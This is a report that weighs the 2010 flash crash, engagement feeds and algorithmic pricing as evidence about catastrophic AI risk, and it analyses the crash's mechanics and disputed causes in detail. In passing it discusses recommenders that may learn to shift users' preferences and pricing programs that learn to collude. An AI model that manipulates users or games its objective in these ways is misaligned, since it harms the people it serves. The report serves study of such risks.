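# Harm from simple-goal algorithms: the 2010 flash crash, engagement feeds and automated pricing as evidence about catastrophic AI risk

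## The argument from three narrow systems to catastrophic risk

A simple-goal algorithm is software that follows a fixed rule, or increases one measured quantity, within a single domain. Brokers, social media companies and retailers run such software every day. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk often cite the 2010 flash crash, engagement feeds and automated pricing as evidence that machines can cause large-scale harm without anything like human intelligence, and without anyone intending the harm.

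The best known of the three cases is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when leading US stock indices fell and recovered within half an hour. At the low point, the market had lost almost $1 trillion in value. A large investor had started a computer program to sell futures contracts (standardized agreements to trade at a set price on a later date), and other firms' programs bought and resold those contracts at high speed.

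Social media feeds are the most familiar case. They select and order posts for each user, and operators often build them to raise engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Critics blame feeds for political extremism, among other things.

Automated pricing has drawn less public attention. Petrol stations and many other sellers use programs to set prices based on past prices, rivals and the weather. Economists have found evidence that these programs can set prices above the competitive level even when nobody has agreed to raise them.

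### What writers on AI risk take from the cases

In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass human intellect, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) draws three lessons from the flash crash. First, simple programs can have complicated and unexpected effects when they interact. Second, a program will keep applying a sensible assumption after it has failed, as happened in 2010 with the assumption that heavy trading volume signals high liquidity, meaning that traders can buy or sell a lot at once without moving the price far. Third, automation can also help, since an automatic pause in trading helped end the crash faster than human supervisors could have. Yet Bostrom calls the episode a digression, because the programs were not very intelligent and the threat they created is "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence. He uses the crash to illustrate how programs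 go wrong and does not claim that it was a small version of the catastrophe he describes in later chapters.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a much bolder argument from feeds in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted at length in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. Designers typically build a feed's algorithm to maximize the probability that a user clicks on an item. It is easier to choose items that predictable users will click on, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. So, Russell argues, the algorithm learns to change users' preferences. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, along with potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, and adds, "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." Russell returned to the theme in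 the BBC's Reith Lectures, claiming, according to Computing's *Social media*, that these algorithms already change what people take in more than any dictator in history has.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the flash crash as a case study of feedback loops, in which a system's output returns as its input and can amplify its behaviour. Feedback loops can also lead to wars and ecological disasters. They say flash crashes differ in their speed, because competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who then have little time to react when something goes wrong. They also discuss pricing programs, which may learn that collusion is profitable even where their developers never wanted it. Their example is the German petrol market, where margins rose after stations adopted pricing software in 2017.

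Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for "gradual loss of control", in which lesser disruptions weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. Chin points out that automated trading took years to spread, and the market then collapsed in minutes. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) groups the crash with the financial crisis of 2007–08, the supply failures of the COVID-19 pandemic and a Soviet nuclear false alarm in 1983, as cases where speed, tight coupling and optimization removed the frictions that had kept a system stable. AISafety.info's *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* cites the crash to argue that software with no agency can still make safety-relevant decisions too quickly for people to respond.

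### Agency and generality

The argument is that the software in these cases lacks both agency and generality, two properties that people often treat as one. Agency means choosing actions by planning toward a goal with a model of the world, and changing the plan when something blocks it. Generality means competence across many unrelated kinds of task.

A system can have a good deal of agency and little generality, or the reverse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate several systems on scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, because it chose its moves without human help but could only play the board game Go. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, because it could translate, advise and write code but waited for a person to start each task. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4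 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Autonomy in their sense, acting without outside direction, is only a part of agency as defined above, and they count generality as a further dimension of agency, but the ratings still show that the two properties can vary separately.

Whether a harmful program lacked agency depends partly on the definition of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from computer science. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The 2010 selling program would qualify because it read trading volumes and placed orders. But it had no model of how the market would respond to its sales and no way to look for another plan, so it would not meet a stricter definition that required these abilities.

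### Three kinds of program under one name

"Simple-goal algorithm" covers programs that work in quite different ways. Some follow a fixed rule that a person wrote. The 2010 selling program tied its rate of sale to recent trading volume, roughly

rate of sale = *k* × recent volume,

where *k* is a constant that the user chose. Volume served as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want to know or achieve, in this case for how much the market could absorb. At no point did the program compare several possible rates and choose the best.

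A basic feed uses past clicks to estimate the probability that a user will click each post, then puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. This is optimization in the strict sense, because the software scores the options by an objective (the quantity an algorithm is built or trained to raise) and selects the highest. But each choice concerns only the next click, and the software treats the user's tastes as fixed.

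Some pricing programs learn by trial and error. Such a program tries a price, records the profit, and over many rounds shifts toward the prices that paid best. Its objective usually includes later profits as well as the present one, in a sum such as

*r*₁ + *δr*₂ + *δ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *r* is the profit in each period and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A learner of this type can discover that a price which loses money today changes how rivals behave tomorrow. It optimizes too, and over a longer horizon than a predictor does, though it need not contain any model of the market it acts on.

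The three types do not correspond exactly to the three industries. Hammond and colleagues mention two Amazon pricing bots, both simple rule-following programs, that in 2011 raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other's prices. Feeds can be learners. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training a recommender over a long horizon gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Russell describes the same mechanism. A system that only predicts the next click has no such incentive, so whether Russell's argument applies depends largely on which kind of feed a company runs. The forum post's author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences, but doubts that existing feeds do, since any gain from making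 users more predictable would be small compared with the gain from showing them what they already want to click.

### Systemic effects and catastrophes

A systemic effect arises from many parts interacting and affects a whole market or society. The idea comes from finance, where "systemic risk" means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market (*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, 2025). But a systemic effect can also be brief or mild, such as a small rise in the price of petrol across a country.

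This report uses "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of a civilization that people cannot undo in time to prevent most of the damage. Chin sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at harm affecting about a tenth of the world's population, allow for eventual recovery, and reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never regain its full potential. This report's definition falls between their two categories, since a civilization might rebuild after a century and still have suffered a catastrophe.

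Writers do not always apply such thresholds to the 2010 crash. Bostrom writes that the selling program's failed assumption had "catastrophic results". Chin calls the crash a "catastrophic event" while acknowledging that it killed no one and took away no human autonomy, which places it well outside Chin's own definition. A reader who misses the change of meaning may mistake the crash for an example of the kind of catastrophe it is supposed to help predict.

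### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument from the three cases runs:

1. Narrow systems have caused systemic harm.
2. The harm needed neither generality nor agency.
3. Greater scale or skill would bring greater harm.
4. So a catastrophe may need neither generality nor agency.

The evidence for the first premise differs from case to case. Hammond and colleagues, for instance, note that later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms (programs that trade in fractions of a second) did not cause the flash crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances.

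The second premise is secure for the selling program but less so for feeds. If Russell is right that a feed learns to alter the user's mind to raise its own reward, then the feed has at least a minimal form of agency and is not an example of harm without agency. If feeds only predict and rank, they lack agency, but then Russell's account of how they do harm fails and another is needed.

Even if both premises hold without qualification, they establish only that narrow systems can do harm of the size already seen. The argument for anything worse depends on a strong version of the third premise, that harm keeps growing with scale or skill until it becomes catastrophic. Many harms grow and then level off. For example, a seller who keeps raising prices eventually loses so many customers that profit falls, so even a perfect profit-maximizing program stops at some price.

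Scale, meaning how many people, markets or machines depend on the software, is also different from skill, meaning how well the software does its task. Whether greater skill makes matters worse depends on the source of the harm. Chin distinguishes hazards of competence, where a system succeeds at something people do not want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. The selling program was a hazard of incompetence, because a more skilful version, with a better measure of liquidity, would have slowed its sales as buyers withdrew. A pricing program that learns to keep prices high has succeeded at its objective, so greater skill could plausibly mean greater harm, at least up to the most profitable price.

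Evidence from one domain also may not apply to another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* argues that a systemic risk always depends on its domain. Pandemics and computer viruses may share an interaction structure, but that of a financial collapse probably occurs nowhere else. If so, a crash in a futures market is weak evidence about power grids or armies until someone shows that their parts interact in a similar way to the market's.

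Most authors who argue from present harm to greater harm reintroduce agency or generality. Russell asks the reader to imagine a "really intelligent" algorithm. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost everything people can, to spread the pattern of the flash crash to far more consequential domains. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) observes that the crash involved algorithms and no AI agents, and warns that autonomous agents would have more flexible ways to exploit such a situation, or might even trigger instability strategically. Chin's pathway to gradual loss of control begins with AIs that have general capabilities. These arguments give reasons to worry about advanced AI, but they do not support the conclusion that catastrophe may need neither agency nor generality, because in each of them the extra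 harm comes from adding one or both.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* defends something close to that conclusion, but its leading examples involve deliberate misuse, and it concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. For accidental harm, the argument needs a narrower third premise than most of its users state, namely that software which stays narrow and does not plan could do civilization-scale damage by becoming more widespread or better at its one task.

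### Three conditions for a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe yields three conditions that any such damage must meet.

The harm must reach a large part of a civilization. It might spread from one system to others, or the same software might run in many places and fail in all of them at once. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the second could happen with newer AI, because if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents, those agents may all act on the same signal at the same time.

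For the harm to become catastrophic, correction must fail. Correction means people noticing a harm and stopping, changing or undoing its cause, either by stepping in at the time or through a safeguard prepared in advance, such as an automatic trading halt. It fails if nobody detects the harm, if people cannot agree on its cause, if those with the power to act gain from leaving things alone, or if people depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would itself do damage.

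The harm must also be irreversible, at least for long enough that most of the damage occurs. This condition is separate from the failure of correction, as one of Chin's comparisons from outside AI helps to show. In 1974, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators, might destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out under a treaty that took effect in 1989. The correction worked, but it took fifteen years and could not undo the skin cancers that researchers attribute to the thinner ozone layer.

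It therefore matters whether people can notice a harm and stop its cause before the damage becomes permanent. A harm that unfolds in minutes is hard to overlook, but people have almost no time to judge how to respond. If the harm unfolds over decades, they have ample time to act but may spend much of it arguing over whether the harm exists.

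## How automated selling produced the 2010 flash crash

The flash crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *The Flash Crash*). In May 2010 the index stood a little above 1,000, so each contract represented just over $50,000 of shares. When a contract expires, the two sides settle the difference in cash rather than exchanging shares. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis. If the index drops, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

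All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange, which CME Group runs from Chicago. Most traders send it limit orders, which state a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Orders that find no match wait in the order book, with buy orders below the current price and sell orders above it. Suppose buyers want 500 contracts at 1,100.00 and 700 more at 1,099.75, the next price step down. A sale of 300 contracts leaves the best buying price at 1,100.00, but a sale of 900 uses up the first 500 contracts and lowers it to 1,099.75. If buyers wanted only 50 contracts at each price, a sale of 900 would push the price down many steps. A market is liquid when its book is deep, meaning that orders for many contracts are waiting near the current price.

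People who want to sell rarely arrive at the same moment as people who want to buy and hold, so intermediaries buy from the sellers and sell to the buyers a little later. High-frequency traders are the fastest intermediaries. They rarely hold much stock for long, so their purchases only postpone the need for a buyer who will hold it.

### The sale and the fall, 2:32 to 2:45

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint account of the crash in September 2010. MarketWatch printed an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). According to this account, investors were already worried about Greek debt on 6 May, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5%. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had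 shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The sale was larger than all the waiting buy orders combined. The regulators did not name the seller, but another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed.

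The company chose a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It could instead have asked a broker to arrange the sale or had staff enter the orders by hand. Within the previous year, it had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while the program used on 6 May sold 75,000 in about twenty minutes.

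For the first nine minutes, the market absorbed the program's selling. The buyers were high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price gaps between markets. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held. Then, from 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the program for the same buyers. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

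High-frequency traders then began buying from one another and reselling within moments, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Few lasting buyers were left. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising.

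### How selling by volume can feed on itself

Hot-potato trading raised volume without adding lasting buyers, so heavy trading no longer meant that buyers were plentiful. A contract that passes through five traders' hands adds five to the volume, but someone still has to buy it and hold it. The program sold faster as volume rose, and its own sales helped raise the volume.

A toy model, much simpler than the real market, shows how strong this loop could become. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose that each contract the program sells sets off *k* contracts of trading in all, including the program's own sale. (This *k* is a new quantity. The constant in the program's selling rule is 0.09.) If total volume is *V*, the program sells 0.09*V* contracts in the next minute, and those sales set off 0.09*kV* contracts of trading. Volume settles when

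*V* = *B* + 0.09*kV*, which gives *V* = *B*/(1 − 0.09*k*).

If nobody resells what the program sells, *k* is 1 and volume settles at 1.1*B*. If *k* is 5, it settles at 1.8*B*. With *k* at 5 and *B* at 10,000 contracts a minute, volume would rise from 10,000 to 14,500, then 16,525, then 17,436, and level off near 18,200. If *k* is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or traders stop reselling. With *k* at 12 and the same *B*, volume would rise from 10,000 to 20,800 in the first minute and to 32,464 in the next.

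The value of *k* on 6 May is hard to estimate. CME Group (2010) puts the program's share of trading while it ran at less than 9%, which implies that more than 830,000 contracts changed hands in about twenty minutes, or roughly 42,000 a minute. The average over the three previous days was about 5,900 a minute. At that slower pace, the same rule would have needed well over two hours to sell 75,000 contracts. But worried investors were trading heavily on 6 May in any case, so some of the sevenfold rise in volume belongs to *B* rather than to the loop.

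The model also leaves out the price. Volume can rise sharply without moving the price if enough people want to buy and keep what others are selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45 there were too few such buyers. Longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. Arbitrageurs and intermediaries absorbed the other 30,000, but only at lower prices.

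### The spread to shares

Arbitrageurs carried the fall into the stock market. SPY, one of the most heavily traded US funds, follows the same index as the E-mini. When the E-mini became cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY or the underlying shares. Such trading keeps the two prices together, but that day it also passed on the selling pressure. In the four and a half minutes from 2:41, the E-mini fell more than 5% and SPY more than 6%.

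The strangest prices came later, in individual shares, when the E-mini was already recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. The fall triggered many of these pauses at about the same time. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Several firms told the regulators they had feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller trades, and many withdrew completely. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together the pauses removed much of the market's buying interest.

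Orders from the public kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Brokers' trading partners would usually have filled these orders themselves, but they sent them on to the exchanges, where few real buyers remained. Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent. When no better offers were left, orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. At one moment, Apple shares traded for almost $100,000 each.

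Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening but let trades at less extreme prices stand, so an investor whose stop-loss order sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss.

### What the trading records show

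Kirilenko and colleagues had records, rarely available to outsiders, of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. The researchers counted an account as an intermediary if it traded often but held little, both from minute to minute and at the end of the day. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They classified accounts using only data from the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its label.

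The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Their combined holdings stayed below 6,000, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed was selling, so they were never likely to absorb the sale, though they could help carry it out.

The researchers also measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. This relationship changed for market makers during the crash. High-frequency traders traded on 6 May much as they had on the days before, with no significant change in the relationship while prices were falling.

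High-frequency traders' usual trading was not especially helpful to a falling market. A textbook market maker buys as the price falls, but high-frequency traders tended, over a few seconds, to sell as it fell, and they were quick to take the last buy orders at a given price before it dropped. From 3 to 5 May they accounted for about 34% of the sales that filled a waiting buy order at the best price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price moved down. Selling this way may do little harm when new buyers arrive every second, but on 6 May buyers were scarce, and the high-frequency traders' sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with further steep falls.

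The results therefore count against the idea that high-frequency programs broke down or suddenly changed strategy, but they do not rule out that the programs contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their data covers only completed trades, so it cannot show who cancelled orders as the market fell. The fall also lasted just over 800 seconds, which leaves little data for detecting a modest change in behaviour.

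### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff concluded that a large automated sale can cause extreme price moves in a market already under stress, especially if the program ignores price. They did not put all the blame on the seller. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit".

CME Group objected on the same day, noting that Waddell & Reed's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May and that the program had sold more than half of its order while the market was rising. In the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. Other traders could not see the size of the whole order. In a statement published in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed similarly argued that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

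Both companies had an interest in this conclusion, but their figures are correct and rule out any account in which the program alone forced prices down. However, the program's share of volume is a poor measure of its influence, because much of the volume in those minutes came from high-frequency traders passing contracts among themselves. Among investors selling for the longer term, the program's 35,000 contracts made up over two-fifths of net sales between 2:32 and 2:45. If the program had not sold and everyone else had acted the same, the remaining sales of about 45,000 contracts would have been smaller than the roughly 50,000 that longer-term buyers took. That is a strong assumption, since some of those buyers probably came in only because prices had fallen. The 5% figure may simply reflect the program's rule of selling 9% of the previous minute's volume. Whenever volume doubled from one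 minute to the next, the program's share of current trading would drop to about 4.5%.

In *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to a different weakness, the connection between markets. Menkveld explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller with buyers elsewhere by buying in the seller's market and reselling in others. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in one market, and a sale that would usually cause little trouble can make the price move sharply. Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices for the same thing in different markets drifted unusually far apart seconds before the steepest falls, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares in the index that fell hardest.

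They call their evidence suggestive. They date the breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling fast for three minutes, so the breakdown could help explain the final plunge but not the start of the slide. Aldrich and colleagues also found that the two markets stayed linked, with SPY orders responding to E-mini price changes within about eight thousandths of a second right up to the pause.

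In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Prosecutors said Sarao's program typically offered to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices a little above the market, or 2,400 in all. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not settle whether the orders caused the crash.

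Aldrich and colleagues think it very unlikely. Using data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011, they estimated how much the price tends to move in the five seconds after sell orders build up at those levels of the book. For 2,400 contracts, the effect was at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). The market fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause, about 37,000 times that maximum. The effect was statistically significant only when they included the day of the crash. The order book was also similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash following.

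An average of mostly ordinary days might miss a rare chain reaction. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that other firms' programs reacted to orders far from the market price and so helped drive ordinary traders away. But if orders as small as Sarao's could crash the market, so could any of millions of other actions that day, and Sarao could not have foreseen the result.

They conclude that the regulators' explanation fits the data, and they built a small simulation to show how it could work. In it, two identical high-frequency programs trade alongside a third participant, who stands in for everyone else. When the price has dropped by at least two steps, a high-frequency program sells to every buyer at the best price and posts new orders one step lower. They defined a crash as a 5% price move within about a minute. The outcome depends mostly on how often the third participant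 is active. None of 100 runs ended in a crash when it acted in 80% of periods, but 53 did when it acted in half of them. Adding sales on the scale of Waddell & Reed's raised these counts to 2 and 68. Since the programs are already designed to sell when the price falls, the simulation can show only that the explanation is coherent. It does suggest that Waddell & Reed's selling mattered less than the absence of other traders.

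The regulators' agreement with Aldrich and colleagues is stronger evidence than their agreement with Kirilenko and colleagues. The regulators' joint report drew on an early version of the Kirilenko paper, and the paper's four authors had all worked for the CFTC. Aldrich and colleagues used other data, including every order at the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini book.

They also identified late price data as a possible cause, though nobody has confirmed it. From 2:42:45, some reports of SPY trades reached the public price feed late, so the feed jumped between current and old prices. On 6 May, SPY's reported prices differed by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times. This happened at most once on any other day they checked. The confusion may have led firms to stop trading, or it may have been a by-product of the rush. The regulators' staff did not consider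 data delays a primary cause.

### Errors in retellings of the crash

Writers on AI often summarize this story, and some of their summaries are wrong. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026), a paper on how AI trading strategies lose their profits as more firms adopt them, says the crash erased about $1 trillion in market value within minutes. It cites Kirilenko and colleagues, but that figure does not appear in their main text. Aldrich and colleagues say only that "hundreds of billions of dollars" vanished and quickly reappeared.

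The two amounts may differ because they start from different points. In a market worth, say, $13 trillion, the sudden drop of 5–6% after 2:41 would be between $650 billion and $780 billion. The low point was 9–10% below the day's opening level, which would be about $1.2 trillion or more, but that fall took most of the trading day. Both amounts measure how far the total value of shares had fallen at the lowest point. Most of that value returned within twenty minutes, and the main indices closed about 3% below the previous day's level. The people who lost money in the crash were mainly those who sold near the bottom and whose trades were not cancelled.

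Meng and Chen also attribute the crash to "homogeneous algorithmic systems" that carried out similar strategies at the same time. But the programs that mattered most on 6 May were quite different. Waddell & Reed's program sold to hedge a portfolio, high-frequency programs bought and resold for tiny profits, and arbitrage programs traded on price gaps between markets. At first, the high-frequency traders bought what Waddell & Reed was selling. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers have no access to the specifications of the programs active that day, so outsiders cannot check how similar any of them were.

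There is some truth in the claim that nearly identical programs caused the crash. High-frequency traders as a group cut their holdings in the same few minutes, and many firms' systems paused in response to the same fall in prices. But the systems that paused shared a safety feature, not a trading strategy. If nearly identical programs had caused the crash, more varied software might prevent another, but variety would help much less against a crash caused by different programs interacting.

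Other retellings are more accurate. Bostrom's point about volume and liquidity is close to what the regulators' staff concluded. Hammond and colleagues describe high-frequency trading as a contributor to the crash, not the cause, which is a reasonable reading, although Kirilenko and colleagues do not go as far as assigning blame.

AISafety.info's point about speed applies to only some of the trading. Nobody could have followed the hot-potato trading as it happened, and the steepest part of the fall took only four and a half minutes. But Waddell & Reed's program had been selling for nine minutes before the steepest part began, and it continued for more than five minutes after the pause.

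## Why the flash crash reversed, and what later market failures add

The E-mini stopped falling when CME Group's computers paused trading for five seconds. At 2:45:28 they detected that the next sales could set off a chain of stop-loss orders, each lowering the price enough to trigger another. During the pause, traders could send and cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them. When matching resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

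The five-second pause was long enough for trading programs to respond, though too short for a person to study the market. The hot-potato trading stopped, and buy orders could collect in the book without sellers taking each one as it arrived. Selling pressure continued, and Waddell & Reed's program sold more than half of its order after the pause, while the price rose. So there was enough money to absorb the whole order, but too little of it was in the market at 2:45. Nothing had happened in those few minutes to make large American companies worth 5% less, and anyone who thought so could profit by buying.

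Bostrom credits the automatic pause with acting faster than human supervisors could have. The timing supports this, but one event is weak evidence, since prices had already fallen so far that buyers might have bought anyway. The pause also had the advantage of stopping all trading in the E-mini, which traded on only one exchange. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own safeguards on 6 May, but many other venues kept trading the same shares. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, report that the NYSE's halts did nothing to calm the market.

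Delays in price data offer a rival explanation of the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that SPY trades were reported late, and Min and Borch report that a computer failure at the NYSE delayed data by up to several seconds. Many programs stopped trading as a precaution, and orders diverted from the NYSE overwhelmed Nasdaq's systems. If doubtful data drove buyers away, prices may have recovered because firms checked their data and resumed trading, and the pause may have mattered little.

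This explanation fits shares better than futures. Shares hit their worst prices after the E-mini had begun to recover, and they recovered over the following minutes as firms confirmed that the prices were real. The E-mini had its own exchange and data feed, and it began to recover almost as soon as the pause ended. But many firms trade both, so doubts about share prices could have kept them out of futures too. One crash is not enough evidence to determine how much each cause contributed.

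The exchanges reversed some of the damage by cancelling the most extreme trades. The decision may also have made the damage worse, because traders knew that cancellations were likely but not which trades would be cancelled. If a firm bought a collapsing share and sold something similar to limit its risk, the exchange could cancel only the purchase, leaving the firm with an unprotected sale just as prices recovered. US regulators later approved clearer thresholds for cancelling trades and banned stub quotes, the one-cent offers that had filled many orders.

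### Price bands and their test in August 2015

In June 2010, US exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes after a 10% price move. One mistaken trade at an absurd price could set off a pause. From 2013, the exchanges replaced the rule with "limit up-limit down", a system of price bands that blocks such trades.

The band for each share depends on its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies it usually extends 5% either side of that average, and for most other shares it is wider. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, no exchange may trade them below $38 or above $42. If the lowest price any seller is asking drops to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. Under this rule, nobody could have sold Accenture shares for a cent. However, the rule limits only how fast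 a share's price can fall. The band follows the average down, so a share can still lose half its value in a day.

A separate circuit breaker covers the whole stock market. It stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The index fell more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, which would have stopped trading under the present rule but did not under the rule then in force. Falls of 7% halted the market on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The pauses gave investors time to compare prices with the news, but prices did not bounce back within minutes, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less.

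The price bands faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Each fund holds a collection of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its holdings, much as they link SPY to the E-mini. These funds and similar products had become a large part of the market. According to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*, their US assets grew from $237 billion in 2004 to over $2 trillion in 2015.

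Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day. The halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying that the price bands had paused trading in many of these products and that some had traded far below the value of their holdings.

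The halts probably helped to cause those discounts. When some of a fund's shares are not trading, an arbitrageur has to value the fund using old prices and cannot sell those shares to offset the risk of buying it, so it makes sense to bid very low or not at all. The fund's price then falls to the edge of its band, and trading in the fund pauses too. The Trade reports that a preliminary SEC study attributed part of the day's volatility to trading regulations and the way markets open. The bands ruled out one-cent trades, but they also interrupted the arbitrage that would have corrected less extreme prices.

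### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A faulty program can ruin the firm that runs it without moving prices far enough to trigger a market-wide safeguard. On 1 August 2012, a dormant program at Knight Capital, a major US trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders. According to the SEC, staff had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-handling servers. The eighth still held the old program, and instructions meant for the new software switched it on. The old program no longer counted the orders it had filled, so it kept trading.

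Knight's staff had 45 minutes, far longer than anyone had on 6 May 2010, but they misread the fault. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old program there as well. The firm lost more than $460 million and never recovered, and a competitor soon acquired it. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most of the loss stood.

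The damage outside Knight was small by comparison. Min and Borch cite the SEC's finding that some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Other traders therefore gained much of what Knight lost. Other firms could take over Knight's business, and the market continued without it.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his theory, complex interaction and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and operators cannot easily follow. Tight coupling means that the output of one part feeds straight into the next, with little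 slack and little time to step in. Safety devices offer limited protection and can even add to the danger, because each is another part that can interact with the rest in unexpected ways.

Min and Borch find both properties in automated markets. US shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and arbitrage spreads price changes between them. Programs monitor the order books and react to each other's orders within millionths of a second. The precautionary pauses of 6 May 2010 and the fund halts of August 2015 fit Perrow's warning about safety devices.

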